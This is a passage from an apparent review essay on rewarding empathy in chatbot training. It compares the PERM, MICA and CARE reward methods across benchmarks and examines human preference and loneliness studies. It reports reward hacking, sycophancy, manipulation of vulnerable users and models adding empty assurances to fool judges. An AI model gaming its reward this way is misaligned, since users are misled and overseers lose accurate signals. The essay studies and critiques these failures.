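Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, object that earlier rewards judge empathy from one side only. In their view, scoring the supporter's wording alone encourages stock phrases, while scoring the user's reaction alone can encourage replies that please without giving real support. They have GPT-4o-mini give four scores, which they convert to a scale from 0 to 1. The scores cover whether the chatbot's private analysis understands the person ($a$), whether the reply expresses that understanding ($b$), whether the person would feel supported ($c$), and whether a bystander would find the reply clear, accurate and free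 of flattery ($d$). The reward is

$$r=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{c}}-0.5\,(1-d)$$

The first term is a harmonic mean, so a single low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. If $a$ and $b$ are 1 and $c$ is 0.25, the ordinary average is 0.75, while the harmonic mean is 0.5. A bystander score of 0.5 then lowers the reward to 0.25.

When the researchers removed the bystander score, the trained model's warmth rose from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, but its practical emotional intelligence fell from 13.4 to 12.5. This is a small but real example of tone improving while substance gets worse. The bystander score seems to limit this problem, but the same judge produces all four scores, so they may share its errors.

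Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, address a different fault. A single reward for a whole conversation doesn't show which replies helped, so a tactless remark in a conversation that ends well gets as much credit as the apology that rescued it. MICA represents the simulated user's unmet needs as three numbers, for understanding, comfort and encouragement to act. Each reply earns a reward for bringing the user closer to having no unmet needs:

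$$r_t=\sqrt{x_{t-1}^2+y_{t-1}^2+z_{t-1}^2}-\sqrt{x_t^2+y_t^2+z_t^2}$$

If the needs are 3, 4 and 0, the distance is 5. A reply that fully meets the need for understanding changes them to 0, 4 and 0, which reduces the distance to 4 and earns a reward of 1. The training also credits a reply for progress later in the conversation, since a good question may help only after the user has answered it.

The training environment was adapted from EMPA, a benchmark that tracks a simulated user's needs in this way. Training raised the EMPA score of the larger model, Qwen3-32B, from 68.9 to 84.2. Its score on EQ-Bench, an emotional intelligence test that MICA did not train on, rose only from 74.0 to 75.7.

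### The same models on three benchmarks

If three benchmarks all measure empathy, a model that improves greatly on one should also improve on the others. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the data for this test of convergent validity. It compares several trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the Sentient Benchmark (called SentientBench in the paper), EMPA and EQBench3, which uses role-play and transcript analysis. Three language models served as judges. The table includes the paper's own method, CARE, in the version that replaces RLVER's reward.

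| Judge | Benchmark | Before training | RLVER | MICA | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SentientBench | 9.1 | 46.5 | 79.0 | 91.4 |
| | EQBench3 | 42.5 | 44.2 | 51.5 | 55.9 |
| | EMPA | 15.4 | 26.1 | 52.1 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SentientBench | 7.6 | 53.1 | 83.5 | 98.9 |
| | EQBench3 | 43.4 | 44.0 | 51.9 | 59.6 |
| | EMPA | 16.0 | 14.7 | 28.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | SentientBench | 31.9 | 65.0 | 82.5 | 96.5 |
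| | EQBench3 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 35.1 | 37.7 |
| | EMPA | 23.0 | 19.2 | 25.4 | 38.4 |

RLVER's gain on SentientBench is at least 33 points under every judge, so the model learned more than the quirks of DeepSeek-V3. But hardly any of the gain carries over to EQBench3, where the largest improvement is 1.7 points. PERM also reports a small gain for RLVER on that benchmark, from 60.1 to 61.8. On EMPA, RLVER improved under one judge and got worse under the other two. RLVER seems to have become much better at satisfying a simulated user with a hidden wish, which is at most a small part of what the other benchmarks measure as empathy.

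Kardia-R1 is a more extreme case. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, training on rubric-based rewards raised its SentientBench score from 31.9 to 63.5 but lowered its EQBench3 score from 32.1 to 24.2 and its EMPA score from 23.0 to 11.8. PERM shows nearly the opposite pattern, with gains on EQBench3 under all three judges but little or no gain on SentientBench. Under every judge, RLVER scores higher than PERM on SentientBench and lower on EQBench3, so which model ranks as more empathetic depends on the benchmark.

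MICA is better evidence that the benchmarks have something in common. It improved in all nine comparisons, and it beat RLVER on SentientBench even though it was trained in a different environment. Across the seven models the researchers compared, the rankings on SentientBench and EQBench3 correlate at 0.79 under DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Most of this agreement comes from the top three models, MICA and two versions of CARE, and the correlation among the other four is zero.

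### Changing the criteria at every turn

CARE changes its scoring criteria during a conversation because people need different things at different moments, whereas earlier rewards applied the same criteria throughout. Someone may want comfort at first, then help understanding what happened, and finally a plan. Before each reply, a trained model writes a new rubric that weights understanding, comfort and practical encouragement and lists specific criteria for each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then scores the reply by that rubric.

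In one example from Huang and colleagues, a user is frustrated by a leaking pipe and a brother who won't help. The rubric gives practical encouragement a weight of 0.45, understanding 0.30 and comfort 0.25. The reply averages 3.5 out of 5 for encouragement, 3.5 for understanding and 2.5 for comfort, so its weighted score is

$$0.45\times 3.5+0.30\times 3.5+0.25\times 2.5=3.25$$

For a parent who blamed herself for her son's withdrawal, CARE gave comfort a weight of 0.45 and encouragement 0.25. With those weights, the same scores would give only 3.05. The difference is small, but the criteria also change. Both changes seem to matter, since holding the weights constant lowered the trained model's SentientBench score from 91.4 to 64.2, and holding the criteria constant lowered it to 41.6.

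CARE improved on the original model in all nine comparisons, a much better record than RLVER's, but the gains range from 5.6 points on EQBench3 when scored by GPT-5.5 to 91 points on SentientBench when scored by Gemini. On EMPA alone, the gain is 80 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 68 by Gemini and 15 by GPT-5.5. A close relative of DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the replies during training, which may explain part of the large gain in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores, but not the gain in Gemini's. The results are good evidence that CARE's replies improved by the standards of several language models, but they can't establish by how much.

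A model can also score very high on one benchmark and still be weak on another. Under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, CARE's small model scored 91.4 on SentientBench but only 55.9 on EQBench3, where GPT-5.5 scored 83.4.

EQBench3 scores warmth separately, and all three judges gave CARE a lower warmth score than RLVER or MICA. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, CARE's score fell from 9.7 before training to 7.8 after.

### What human judges preferred

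Huang and colleagues also asked 15 people with backgrounds in psychology to compare replies from CARE, RLVER and MICA. Each person read 30 conversations from a pool of 50 and chose the best of three anonymous replies to the user's last message. Leaving out ties, they chose CARE 224 times (51.5%), RLVER 107 times and MICA 104 times. If they had no preference, they would have chosen each model about a third of the time.

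This is the best evidence for CARE, because it doesn't depend on a language model's opinion. CARE had some advantage, since the researchers had trained its rubric writer on human preferences they collected in the same way. Even so, on 166 pairs of replies held out of training, the reply that people preferred scored higher on the rubrics in only 59% of cases and lower in 29%, with ties in the rest.

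The human judges' choices don't support the large gap between MICA and RLVER on the benchmarks. Under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MICA scored 79.0 on SentientBench and RLVER scored 46.5, yet the judges chose the two about equally often, possibly because they judged single replies. SentientBench scores whole conversations, and MICA's method is meant to help most over many turns. Another possibility is that the simulated users may reward something that people with a psychology background don't value.

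In PERM's user study, 68 participants from an online platform compared replies from PERM, whose reward is built on psychological theory, with those from the original model and from a model trained on a general-purpose reward. On EQBench3 scenarios, participants found PERM more empathetic than the original model 68.8% of the time and more empathetic than the general-purpose one 66.7% of the time. On everyday emotional conversations, the figures were 62.5% and 50.0%, each with a margin of error of about 10 points, so participants showed no overall preference between PERM and the general-purpose model on those conversations.

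In both studies, people compared replies to prepared conversations, so they chose the replies they preferred as onlookers. Onlookers' ratings can differ greatly from those of the person receiving the support, as Kumar and colleagues found with experts.

### What would show that users were helped

To show that an empathy reward helps people, researchers would need to recruit people who want support with a real problem and randomly assign them to the version of the model from before or after training, without telling them which. They would measure distress before the conversation, immediately afterwards and some weeks later. This design is practical, since Hackenburg and colleagues used random assignment to test their persuasion reward, but it needs far more people than a preference study. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, a small but worthwhile effect, would take about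 400 people in each group.

Measuring mood alone would not be enough, so researchers should also ask what people did next, such as whether they settled a quarrel, talked to anyone else about it or came to rely on the chatbot. They should separately analyse people who wanted to hear that they were not at fault, because a high emotion score is most likely to conflict with real help in these cases.

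A cheaper study could test the simulator itself. People would talk to a chatbot about their own problems and rate their mood after each reply. The simulator would then predict those ratings from the conversation and a description of the person. Accurate predictions would be much better evidence for the emotion score than a questionnaire completed by DeepSeek-V3. The study would have to include replies from both the original and the trained model, because the trained model's are the most likely to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

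## Performed and genuine rapport

A chatbot can score well for empathy without its user gaining anything like a relationship. Rapport is mutual attention and trust, so it depends on both parties, not only on how one of them talks. A physiotherapist who rarely smiles can have excellent rapport with a patient after six sessions because she remembers which stairs give him trouble and he tells her when he has skipped his exercises.

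Tone, liking and engagement can all occur without rapport. A recorded announcement can have a warm tone, viewers can like a newsreader who doesn't know them, and a gambler can spend hours at a slot machine. Developers can measure each from one side, using a judge's score for tone, a user's rating for liking and time spent on an app for engagement. Rapport is harder to measure because it also depends on what the other party attends to and on what happens over time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Living with AI Companions* that human relationships involve reciprocity, mutual investment and shared experiences, and that chatbot interactions may not bring the same benefits.

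A score for one reply can describe at most one party's contribution to rapport. Training on that score might improve the model's contribution or only make the model better at appearing to contribute.

### Surface acting and deep acting

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild used the term "emotional labor" for managing feelings as part of a paid job, and she distinguished two ways workers do it. In surface acting, they change only the display, as when a flight attendant smiles at a passenger who has just sworn at her. In deep acting, they try to change the feeling. The attendant might tell herself that the passenger is terrified of flying until she feels some sympathy for him, and smile because of it.

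A surface actor and a deep actor who write the same reply get the same reward if the reward is based only on text. But training strengthens whatever inside the model produced the high-scoring replies. In one model, that might be a habit of opening with a condolence whenever someone mentions a death, while in another it might be a representation of what has upset this particular user, which shapes the whole reply. The second model would have something like the result of deep acting, whether or not it felt anything.

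Rewarding text could in principle train either performed or genuine rapport, and a developer can't tell which from the score alone. The comparison with acting is also imperfect, because a flight attendant's smile may hide her anger, while a model that writes stock condolences may have no other feeling to hide.

### Empathy checklists in medical training

Medical schools have long had to score displays of feeling, often by testing students with standardized patients, people who play the same case for every student. Examiners can use a checklist with items such as whether the student acknowledged the patient's worries. In *Rituals of verification* (2008), Wear and Varley accept that simulation has an important place in medical education, but question whether it can provide evidence of empathy below the surface. The patients aren't really worried or dependent, and the students know that someone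 is evaluating them. Wear and Varley argue that students often respond with formulaic, superficial behaviours associated with good communication, and suggest narrative work as a better way to develop authentic feeling.

The article is a debate, not a study of students' behaviour, so it doesn't show that checklists make doctors less caring. A student who learns to ask "What worries you most?" to earn marks may still hear the answer, and the patient is probably better off than if nobody had asked.

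A checklist might even help students whose problem is expressing empathy. Kumar and colleagues found that people often feel empathy but fail to express it. Their 968 participants offered support to a language model that played someone with personal or workplace troubles. In a randomized experiment, brief personalized feedback from a language model brought participants' replies closer to the norms of empathic communication than either a video or no coaching did.

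The experiment measured only what participants expressed, so it can't show whether the coached participants cared more. This limitation matters less if they already cared and just didn't know how to express it. A developer who trains a chatbot on the same norms can't assume that the chatbot already cares, because nobody knows whether it has any feelings to express.

### Emotion scores at work

Some employers use software to infer workers' feelings from their faces, voices, messages or wearable sensors. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers for about 90 minutes each. Six knew that such software monitored them at work. The other nine imagined being monitored this way, for example by supposing that their employer's existing cameras could also detect emotions.

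The workers saw the software as a deep violation of privacy. Roemmich and colleagues conclude that it may enforce emotional labor, for example by making workers smile when they feel sad or upset. They also found that workers may fake emotions to keep their real ones private. An employer who introduced the software to learn how staff feel could therefore know less than before.

These interviews recorded what workers experienced or expected, not whether the software was accurate, and 15 people are too few to show how common surface acting becomes under monitoring. Participants in a study by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues similarly expected either to conform, partly through emotional labor, or to refuse, for example by quitting. The researchers argue that some of the harms would persist even if the software were accurate and unbiased. According to the University of Michigan School of Information,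 workers report that trying to get favorable readings from such a system distracts them and reduces their performance.

More white-collar workers now face this kind of monitoring, according to Tech Brew, and the United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's ban.

Workers and medical students have reasons beyond a score to care about people. A nurse who has learned to smile because software scores her warmth may also want her patient to recover. A chatbot trained on tone scores may have no such motive, so the scores could have more influence on what it learns.

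### The argument from display to performance

The workplace and the medical school suggest an argument against training on tone scores in general:

1. The score rewards displays of attention.
2. Displays of attention are cheaper to produce than attention to a person's interests.
3. Training finds the cheaper way to raise the score.
4. So training on the score produces a performance of attention without the real thing.

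A score from any judge given only a transcript rewards displays of rapport. This is less true of a reward based on what later happened to people, such as the measured changes of opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues used. Most tone scores are not tied to outcomes in this way.

A chatbot doesn't get tired of listening, but training usually penalises it for moving away from the starting model. This favours behaviour that earns a high reward without changing the model much. Suppose that stock condolences earn a reward of 0.6 with a penalty of 0.1, while replies that follow the details of someone's story earn 0.7 with a penalty of 0.3. Training then favours the condolences, because their net reward is 0.5 and that of the detailed replies is 0.4.

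Now suppose the judge marks down any reply that would suit every bereaved person equally well, so that stock condolences earn only 0.3. Their total falls to 0.2, below the 0.4 for attentive replies. This illustrates the best answer to the argument, that at some level of difficulty the easiest way to look attentive is to be attentive. If a user says on Monday that her mother has a scan on Thursday, and the judge rewards the model for asking about it on Friday, the model has to keep track of the scan because no stock phrase would earn the reward.

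The reply has some experimental support, since Echo-N1 reports a better reward from a judge that saw the whole conversation than from one that saw only the chatbot's messages. It also becomes stronger as models improve, because a capable model already follows long conversations closely and needs little further change to do so when the subject is grief.

A model can pay close attention to what someone says without serving their interests. The models that learned to target vulnerable users in Williams and Carroll's experiments had to pay close attention to those users in order to manipulate them. A harder test can force a model to understand people better, but the model will use that understanding for whatever the score rewards. If the score measures how pleased users are, the model will learn to please them even when that is bad for them.

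Tests can also be too hard to learn from. RLVER reports that training with a more demanding simulated user gave worse results. Training also doesn't always lead to the easiest way to score well, because it can only reinforce replies that the model sometimes writes. A model that rarely uses stock phrases may never learn to rely on them, even if they score well.

The argument is therefore too strong if "performance" means that the model pays no attention to the user, because a demanding score can train close attention. It is more convincing if it concerns the purpose of that attention, because nothing in a tone score ties the attention to the user's interests. People disagree about what rapport requires, and so about whether attention that happens to serve someone well could amount to rapport.

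### What the other party has to be or do

Some critics think rapport requires someone who feels something or gives something up. In their survey of artificial emotion, Li and colleagues report the sociologist Sherry Turkle's warning that emotional robots offer "companionship without friendship" and may gradually lead people to forget the value of genuine human interaction.

*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), by the psychologist Anat Perry, proposes that genuine human empathy changes what people expect about closeness and future commitment, and that it does this less well when it takes little effort or is automated or outsourced. A friend who stays on the phone until two in the morning gives you some reason to think she would do it again. In *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), Perry describes experiments in which perceived human effort strongly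 predicted empathy, trust and support. Her work offers an explanation of why people value empathy that takes effort, but it doesn't show that effortless support can't help them.

Others care more about how reliably the other party behaves. People avoid empathizing when they are tired, and they find it easier with those close to them than with strangers. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues point out in *In praise of empathic AI* that AI can simulate empathy without these human biases, though they also acknowledge serious pitfalls. Schaich Borg and Read argue in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* that different uses of empathic AI need different combinations of the abilities associated with empathy. For instance, a program that helps a manager word a redundancy letter has to predict how the reader will feel, but hardly needs to share the feeling.

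If rapport depends on conduct, a chatbot has to earn it over time, by remembering what users tell it, keeping its promises and telling them things they don't want to hear. High scores on single replies don't meet this standard. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement about the withdrawn update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, it said, the replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Unlike most friends, a chatbot can also change its manner in a single weekend, because the company can update it for every user.

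A third group thinks that benefit to the user counts even if the rapport is an illusion. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe this view as focused on the recipient. Its proponents consider whether the person feels cared for, comforted or validated, regardless of whether the empathy is real. Inzlicht and colleagues propose on similar grounds that AI expressions of empathy could improve human welfare.

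The psychologist Mark Thornton, who is more critical, compares chatbot empathy to a placebo in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*. The comparison suggests that an illusion of rapport might bring real relief, as a sugar pill can. But a placebo's effect depends partly on what patients believe about it. If chatbot empathy works the same way, it may help less once users remember that they are talking to a chatbot.

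### When readers know that a chatbot wrote the reply

Researchers can test how much the source matters by showing people the same kind of reply with different labels. People usually rate AI replies well when they don't know the source. Wenger and colleagues describe a study in which medical professionals preferred an AI's answers to a doctor's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations, using health questions from a Reddit forum. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* compared AI with trained crisis responders.

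Thornton explains such results by analogy with the wisdom of crowds, in which many people's combined judgements are often better than one person's. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, he argues that a model's apparent skill may simply reflect the best of what people have written. If so, a tired doctor answering a stranger's question is competing with something like a selection of many people's best writing.

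The advantage shrinks when people believe that AI wrote the reply. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received replies that were all AI-generated. Participants rated replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive than those labelled as AI, and the human label also produced more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. Participants who suspected that AI had helped write a reply labelled as human gave it lower ratings.

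The effect can be modest. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, the AI label lowered ratings of empathy by 0.27 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen rating of "human" advice would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of "AI" advice about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Labelling the advice as the work of a human with AI help lowered ratings almost as much, by 0.26. *Third-party evaluators* summarizes a study in which people who received correctly labelled replies felt equally heard by AI and by humans. The AI replies were better, which seems to have offset the effect of the label.

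Wenger and colleagues let people choose between human and AI replies instead of assigning them a source. Participants imagined a painful event, such as visiting their father and finding that he had died in his sleep, then picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". The labels were accurate. In three studies, participants chose the human deck 57.1%, 57.8% and 62.1% of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher, by more than 0.8 of a point on a seven-point scale in each of the first two studies.

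The human replies in those two studies came from five undergraduate research assistants. In the third study, which used selected human replies, some by trained crisis responders, the AI's advantage fell to about 0.2. This fits Thornton's explanation, since a carefully chosen human reply is better than an average one. The comparison is also not entirely fair, because people rated AI replies only when they had chosen AI, perhaps because they expected it to help.

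The results for effort complicate Perry's account. Participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had, by 0.78 points on a five-point scale in the second study. Replies that seemed more effortful also got higher ratings for empathy, and this link was stronger for human replies than for AI ones. Readers therefore seem to judge effort partly from the text, and a model can learn to write text that looks effortful without making any effort. A score for perceived effort would then be no better a guide to commitment than a score for warmth.

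The review *AI-Generated Empathy* finds the same pattern across the recent literature, and adds that people still prefer human empathy even when they sometimes have to wait for it. Many people apparently want more from a sympathetic reply than the words. This partly supports the view that the other party has to feel or give up something, though a preference for human empathy doesn't show that it does people more good.

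The label effect also makes scores harder to validate, because developers often check a judge against readers who don't know the source of a reply, while a chatbot's users normally do. Rubin and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings and caring about them, so the label could change which reply is rated best. If it lowered every reply's rating equally, the ranking would stay the same and training wouldn't be affected.

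Suppose that readers who see no AI label give "I feel your pain" an 8 and a reply that shows careful understanding a 7.5. If the label lowers the first score by a full point and the second by only 0.2, users who know they are talking to an AI will rate the replies 7 and 7.3. A judge that perfectly matched the readers who saw no label would therefore train the chatbot to write the reply its users like less.

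### Loneliness after weeks and months

Ratings of single replies can't show whether rapport develops or whether people benefit from talking to a chatbot. Studies that follow users over time are more useful, though none of those below compares a chatbot before and after training on a tone score.

The closest study is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They used instructions to the model to make the engaging voice more responsive and expressive in both intonation and content.

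Participants with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 4.35 for those using text. But in the revised analysis, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. These results are a good reason not to treat engagement as a sign of rapport.

The first version of the paper reported small differences, such as less loneliness with either voice than with text, but the revised results replace them. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. That is only a correlation, and people who were getting lonelier may have talked to it more. Fang and colleagues also point out that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all raises or lowers loneliness. The average participant used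 it for only 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

Other trials have compared chatbot users with a control group. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants who talked to a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session, and on most days they were less lonely than the control group. The control group also became less lonely over the week, so taking part in the study may explain some of the improvement. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to spend 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing games, and found no significant overall effect on social health.

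PsyPost reports a more favourable study, in which students who used Replika were less lonely after one, three and five months than a group that had access to counselling and mental-health events. The two groups had started with similar scores. This is the best evidence among these studies for a lasting benefit, and the weaker results of shorter trials aren't a reason to dismiss it.

The most direct comparison with a human relationship is a University of British Columbia experiment described in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot helped no more than the journal did.

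The researchers had designed the chatbot to be highly supportive, while the fellow students were picked at random. The stranger still helped more, though the chatbot may well have had the better tone. The study can't show which feature of the stranger mattered. It might have been shared experience of the first term, the need to give support as well as receive it, or the possibility of meeting for coffee, all of which are features of a relationship rather than of a message.

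Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, told 404 Media that people do say they feel better when asked immediately after talking to AI. In the same article, the psychologist Dunigan Folk suggested that chatbots may be "social junk food", pleasant at the time but less nourishing than human relationships. A reward based on how a user feels at the end of a conversation, like RLVER's, would capture the immediate relief but not any later effects.

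Year-long studies are less conclusive because participants chose for themselves how much to use chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Greater social use of chatbots predicted greater loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. It did not predict lower scores on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. The authors urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

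Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept using chatbots more heavily for social purposes tended to spend less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This link through reduced in-person contact was weak, with one standard deviation more intense chatbot use associated with about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being. The survey measured later chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same point, so unhappy people may have been withdrawing from others and turning to chatbots.

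These findings don't show that users are addicted or that they form the kind of bond children have with their parents. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people's connections with robots and chatbots can be personally meaningful, but that the evidence does not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

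In the newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reported seeing more people in person. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered a follow-up survey. The researchers found no significant effect on participants' emotional state or broader well-being.

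The effect on loneliness is small, and the participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. But the effect is hard to attribute to false rapport, because most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that chatbots replace small occasions for contact with other people. Some participants wrote that during the two weeks they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. A judge that scores a chatbot's replies can't account for any lost contact, because the transcript doesn't show it.

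## Ways to make the scores safer to train on

Developers can reduce several faults of tone scores, but a judge that reads only transcripts still cannot detect that a user has stopped phoning her friends. Researchers have tested some of the remedies, mostly on tasks where the right answer is clearer than it is when comforting someone.

### Averaging several scorers

Averaging the scores of five reward models makes them harder to exploit if the models overrate different replies, because a reply that one model overrates gets lower scores from the other four. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by training five language models from scratch with different random seeds and building reward models on them. They used the reward models to choose among draft summaries of Reddit posts, and judged the results with a larger reward model. With a single reward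 model, the chosen summary beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models built on the same language model raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five built on different ones raised it to 90%.

Averaging didn't help with faults that all five reward models shared. When the researchers trained a chatbot by reinforcement learning on the average score, about half of its answers were lists, compared with only about 8% of the answers annotators preferred. A model trained to summarise began to write summaries twice as long. The reward models had all learned from the same human choices, and they gave the same wrong scores to replies unlike any in that data.

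LLM judges from different companies share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same pairs of replies. Each picked the better reply 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. If $J$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the error in their average score has variance

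$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

For these three judges that comes to $0.71\sigma^2$, compared with $0.33\sigma^2$ for three independent judges. The three are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and no number of judges this similar could be equivalent to more than 1.8. In the earlier worked example, only 25% of each gain in the score was real support. Averaging three such judges would raise that to 32%, and three independent ones would raise it to 50%. The 0.56 comes from general questions, so judges of tone may share more or fewer of their errors.

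Adding judges that differ more can make a panel less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added three Gemini models and five small open models, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, down from 93.3% with the original three. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent votes. On one dataset, the best single judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. Better methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved.

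Developers can't find shared errors by looking for disagreement among judges. If three judges all give a reply 8, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all three overrated it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that developers can't distinguish these cases using the judges' scores alone, so they need an outside measure of quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that averaging reward models is guaranteed to limit reward hacking, but only when the models are unbiased.

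An experiment with arithmetic problems suggests that the outside measure can be small. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward when a judge believed its answer was correct. Accuracy improved at first and then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to add empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging four judges didn't prevent the collapse, but showing the judge the correct answer to 1% of the problems largely did. Comforting someone has no single correct answer, so the closest substitute is probably a small set of reports from people who received the replies.

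### Adding rewards for accuracy and penalties for agreement

If a tone score ignores accuracy, a developer can add a second reward for accuracy. Shi and colleagues tried this when they trained a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning. They used the PERM reward, whose bystander score covers accuracy, and subtracted a penalty for very long replies. The model's counselling score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, but its accuracy on trivia fell from 35% to 29%, and its score for honesty under pressure fell from 26% to 20%.

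This was a single run, so the exact losses are uncertain. The weakness was probably that the judge rated accuracy without a reference answer, in emotional conversations with few facts to check. Rewards that software can verify look more promising. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* combined a reward for matching a known answer with a judge's assessment of whether the model's answer was faithful to a supplied text. Adding the judge raised the score on a new test of faithfulness from 61.8% to 70.4%, but lowered accuracy on questions like those used in training from 62.1% to 57.0%.

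For a companion chatbot, a developer could include training conversations in which a distressed user states a false belief, and check each reply against the known answer. Adding a reward for accuracy to the reward for tone would still let a very warm reply make up for a factual error. The developer could instead give no credit for tone unless the reply passes the factual check, but neither experiment tried this.

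A more direct remedy is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ whenever the chatbot agrees with a user who is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common than it was in the starting model. With $r$ for the reward and $\beta$ for the weight on distance from the starting model,

$$\lambda=\beta\log\frac{\text{average of }e^{r/\beta}\text{ over agreeing replies}}{\text{average of }e^{r/\beta}\text{ over correcting replies}}$$

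and $\lambda$ is zero if this is negative. If every agreeing reply earns 0.5 more than every correcting one, the penalty is 0.5. Now suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and agreeing replies earn the same as correcting ones, except that one in 100 earns 5 points more. The average advantage of agreeing is only 0.05, but the penalty has to be 0.91, because training would make that rare reply much more common.

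The paper doesn't train a model with this penalty, though it cites an earlier study in which a similar one reduced sycophancy when a system chose among drafts. The penalty only prevents an increase, so it doesn't reduce the sycophancy that models already have before preference training. It also depends on software that can detect agreement, and a chatbot could learn to endorse a false belief so subtly that the software misses it.

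*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes penalising replies that mirror the user's emotion. Software rates how similar the message and reply are in sentiment, and the reward falls by 0.1 times the amount by which similarity exceeds 0.3. A reply with a similarity of 0.8 would lose 0.05. The paper offers these values as a theoretical baseline, not an experimental result. The penalty might discourage a chatbot from feeding someone's anger, but the chatbot could still calmly agree with a false belief.

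### Controlling length and stock phrases

Length is easy to control because software can count it. In another of the arithmetic experiments, the judge also received each solution's character count and reported whether it was between 200 and 500. The average solution shrank by nearly half, with no significant loss of accuracy.

A length penalty helps only if padding is the problem. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained made more mistakes than the originals but wrote shorter replies, so a length penalty wouldn't have caught them. It would have worsened the fault that Eisenstein and colleagues found: models rewarded for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

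Stock phrases are harder to control. If a developer bans "that sounds really hard", the model can switch to "that must be so difficult". Marking down generic replies, as in the earlier example of stock condolences, probably works better because swapping in a synonym doesn't make a reply more specific. Developers can also count how often a feature appears before and after training, as Eisenstein and colleagues did with lists. A jump from 8% to 50% is a warning sign even if it's unclear whether lists are bad.

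### Waiting for users' later reports

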